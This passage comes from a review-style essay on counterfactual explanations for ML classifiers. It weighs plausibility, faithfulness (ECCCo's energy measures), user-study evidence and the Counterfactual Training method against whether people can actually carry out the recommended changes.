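The human images were also nearest to typical examples of the new class, as measured by how similarly the network responds to two images. But on LOF, the measure most similar to P, they scored worse than both REVISE and the prototype method. REVISE had the best LOF scores, although the network was less confident about its digits than about those from any other source. Optimizing for LOF would therefore not necessarily produce the kind of images people draw.

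Delaney and colleagues averaged all the human edits of each image before comparing them with the machine versions. This probably made the human images look more typical, because averaging removes individual quirks. Averaging cannot explain why the human edits changed the images more, since an average image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average. The task matters more than the averaging, because the students were correcting 5s that the network had misread and knew the correct class, whereas a refused applicant does not know which decision was correct. Nobody in the experiment had to learn anything from the finished images either.

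Two other results from Förster and colleagues suggest that the smallest change is not always the most convincing. People found counterfactuals from the group's own method more typical, realistic and suitable than those from Wachter's method, according to the literature review by Delaney and colleagues. Keane and colleagues report that people also preferred the group's explanations with two or three changed features to those with only one.

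### Do people learn more from real examples?

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer used an online game to test learning. Players run a zoo for aliens, and in each of 12 rounds they choose how many leaves of five plants to feed to their pack, which then grows or shrinks. After every second round, the game shows them which choices would have produced better results. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw only combinations from the training data.

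The researchers expected the second group to learn more, because real examples might help players build an accurate picture of the data. They recruited 100 people and analysed 74 after excluding those who failed checks for attention and effort, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the second group. The closest group did better, and its lead grew during the game. The lead was statistically significant in the last two rounds, at 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations, but not when averaged over all 12 rounds.

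Neither group did clearly better on other signs of learning. Both made decisions at about the same speed and rated the explanations similarly for helpfulness, at 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. When asked afterwards which plants mattered, players in the closest group judged 2.85 of the five correctly on average, compared with 3.21 in the training-data group and 2.5 expected from guessing. Only the training-data group did significantly better than guessing, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

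Pack size also exaggerates differences in skill. Each round multiplies the pack by a factor between 0 and 2, so a player who finds the best combination three rounds before the end can finish with eight times as many aliens. A few early discoveries could produce much of the gap in the last rounds.

The experiment is better evidence about the drawbacks of larger changes than about the value of plausibility. The full dataset contained every possible combination of plants equally often, and Kuhl and colleagues trained the model on a small sample of it so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. If the sample was random, it contained a little over a quarter of the possible combinations, and the missing ones were no less realistic than the rest. Players in the training-data group therefore had to compare their choices with more distant examples, even though the restriction excluded no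 impossible ones.

Kuhl and colleagues also warn that their players were novices in an invented world, where no combination of plants could seem odd to them. But a loan applicant knows roughly what people earn and would probably dismiss a negative salary at once. The result is more relevant to users without such knowledge, who might include a new employee learning how an unfamiliar system behaves. Even for them, it supports small changes only when the resulting cases are possible.

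The answer depends heavily on one experiment because there were so few others. In their 2021 survey, Keane and colleagues found that 36 of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included a user study. Of 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested that method on people and only seven compared it with another method. Many of the studies had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics. In 2026, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* still described the evidence on whether automatic measures match human judgments as limited.

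Explanations can also persuade people without teaching them. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that gave advice on insulin doses. Counterfactual explanations did not improve people's ability to predict the right advice, and people followed the app even when it was wrong.

### Can a plausible counterfactual misrepresent the model?

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* argues that a realistic explanation can hide what a model has learned. It gives the example of a simple network that classifies handwritten digits with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Three methods each changed the same image of a 9 into one that the network gave a high probability of being a 7. Wachter's method returned an image almost identical to the 9, a method by Schut and colleagues returned one that looked like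 an adversarial example, and REVISE returned something close to a proper 7.

Each image therefore correctly represents the network's prediction. But REVISE's image looks like a 7 largely because a separate autoencoder has learned what digits look like. Someone who saw only that image might conclude that the network recognises 7s by their shape, even though it also classifies a barely altered 9 as a 7.

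The paper therefore distinguishes two standards. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of its class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the model itself has learned. To estimate the model's distribution, the paper uses the raw score that a network gives each class before it converts the scores to probabilities. The negative of that score is the "energy" of an input x for the target class y, written E(x, y), so inputs with low energy are the ones the model most strongly associates with the class. The paper generates examples by starting from a random input and repeatedly moving it towards lower energy, with some random noise r added at each step:

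$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla_x E(x_j,y)+\epsilon_j r_j$$

The step size is ε. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance to the examples generated this way. The paper's implausibility score is the same average taken over real examples instead.

ECCCo, the paper's proposed method, searches for counterfactuals that have low energy and low predictive uncertainty and are fairly close to the original input. The table shows results on California housing data for two kinds of model, where lower scores are better. Joint energy models learn both to classify examples and to generate realistic ones.

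| Model and search method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks, REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks, ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models, Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models, REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models, ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful of the three but the least plausible. For the joint energy models, ECCCo's and REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally faithful and close in plausibility. This fits the paper's claim that faithful counterfactuals are plausible when the model has learned realistic patterns.

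It is less clear from the results whether searching for realistic counterfactuals produces misleading explanations. Even on the ordinary networks, REVISE, which searches for realistic counterfactuals, was slightly more faithful than Wachter's method, which searches for the smallest change. ECCCo's advantage over REVISE on those networks was only about 7 per cent, and some advantage is to be expected because ECCCo minimises the same energy that is used to generate the comparison examples.

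The measure also depends on more than the model's predictions. If s is the raw score for each class, the usual conversion to probabilities is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)}}$$

Adding the same amount c(x) to every class's score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The energies change, however, and so do the examples generated from them. Two models could therefore assign the same probabilities to every possible applicant, yet the same counterfactual could get a different faithfulness score under each model. The score describes the network's internal workings, which may interest an engineer, but an applicant would see no difference in the models' predictions.

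Laugel and colleagues prioritize the needs of the person receiving the explanation, such as the physician in their example, who needs explanations based on real cases. Their argument is strong when the physician wants to know what might change a patient's diagnosis, but weaker when the physician is deciding whether to trust the diagnostic tool. The physician then needs to know if a meaningless fluctuation in one measurement would also change the tool's diagnosis, and a search that accepts only realistic patients will not reveal this. A hospital could examine the unrestricted counterfactuals before buying the tool and show staff the realistic ones afterwards.

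### Training the model to have plausible counterfactuals

The conflict would shrink if the model itself had learned more realistic patterns. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, propose to produce such models by generating counterfactuals during training. In each round, the method searches for counterfactuals to a sample of training examples and compares them with real examples of the target class. It then adjusts the model to lower the energy of the real examples and raise that of the counterfactuals. Leaving out a term that keeps the energies from growing too large, the model minimises

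$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda_1\big[E(x^+,y^+)-E(x',y^+)\big]+\lambda_2\,\text{adversarial loss}$$

Here x⁺ is a real example of the target class y⁺, x′ is a counterfactual, and the λs set the weight of each term. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two energies become harder to separate and their effects balance out. The adversarial loss reuses early steps of each search, when the input has hardly changed. Training the model to keep the original class for these inputs makes its predictions harder to flip with trivial changes.

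The method can also protect features that a person cannot change. It ignores any lack of realism in those features, so the model has to become more realistic through the other features. The table compares the method with a conventionally trained network on four real datasets. The "found" columns give the share of searches that reached the desired class when every feature could change.

| Data | Fall in implausibility | Fall in change distance with age fixed | Found, ordinary training | Found, counterfactual training |
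|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2% | 4.0% | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 10.7% | 44.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | −18.2% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 66.0% | 100% | 94% |

Neither improvement on the Adult data was statistically significant, and the gains in plausibility on the other three datasets were modest. The averages also cover only the searches that succeeded. On the credit card data, searches on the new model failed for 28 per cent of cases, so part of the improvement could come from leaving out the difficult cases. Altmeyer and colleagues note that longer searches can raise the success rate, and that an explanation may be of little use if it demands a very large change.

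On Give Me Some Credit, the method substantially reduced ordinary accuracy and made the model more sensitive to age, even though age was a protected feature. On the other datasets, accuracy was largely unaffected and the models were much more robust to adversarial changes. A bank that adopted the method would change its lending decisions as well as its explanations, so it would have to test the new model as carefully as any other replacement. An outside party with access only to the finished model could not use the method.

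### Real examples do not show what a person can change

An explanation can be faithful and plausible and still give bad advice. P compares the end point with other people but doesn't account for how this applicant could get there. Suppose a refused applicant earns £10,000 and has saved £10,000, and the recommended change is to earn £20,000. Their income and savings would then match Customer A's exactly, so P would be 0. But if the only job at that salary is in another city and moving costs £5,000, they will arrive with half their savings. The bank's model may then refuse them again, even though they made the recommended change.

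The search treated income and savings as if the applicant could change one without affecting the other. Kuhl and colleagues point out that this was true of the plants in their game but is rarely true in life. A formula for distance to real customers can detect an unusual combination of income and savings, but it does not show how a move would affect either one.

Changing a prediction also does not necessarily change the outcome the model is trying to predict. Suppose a diagnostic tool has learned that people who take blood pressure tablets are more likely to have heart disease. For a patient on tablets, the counterfactual might be the same patient without them. This counterfactual could lie very close to real, healthy people and be faithful to the model. Stopping the tablets would lower the predicted risk, but it might also raise the patient's blood pressure and make heart disease more likely.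 The tool learned that tablets and disease occur together, which is enough for prediction but does not show what will happen if a patient stops taking them.

Explicit constraints deal with part of this problem. CARE, for example, uses them to stop its search from changing race or sex. *Counterfactual Training* also defines actionability separately from plausibility. Altmeyer and colleagues concede that protecting a feature may achieve little if another feature carries the same information. If a bank fixed age but allowed changes to years of employment, it might still give young applicants advice they could follow only by getting older. They also warn that a model's owner could steer explanations towards features that disadvantaged groups find harder to change, such as education.

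To know whether an applicant can achieve a change, the bank needs information about the applicant's circumstances and the effects of each action. Records of earlier applicants before and after they tried the same change would help, especially if the bank could compare those applicants with similar people who did not try it. A reference set of approved customers records each person only once, after whatever they did to qualify.
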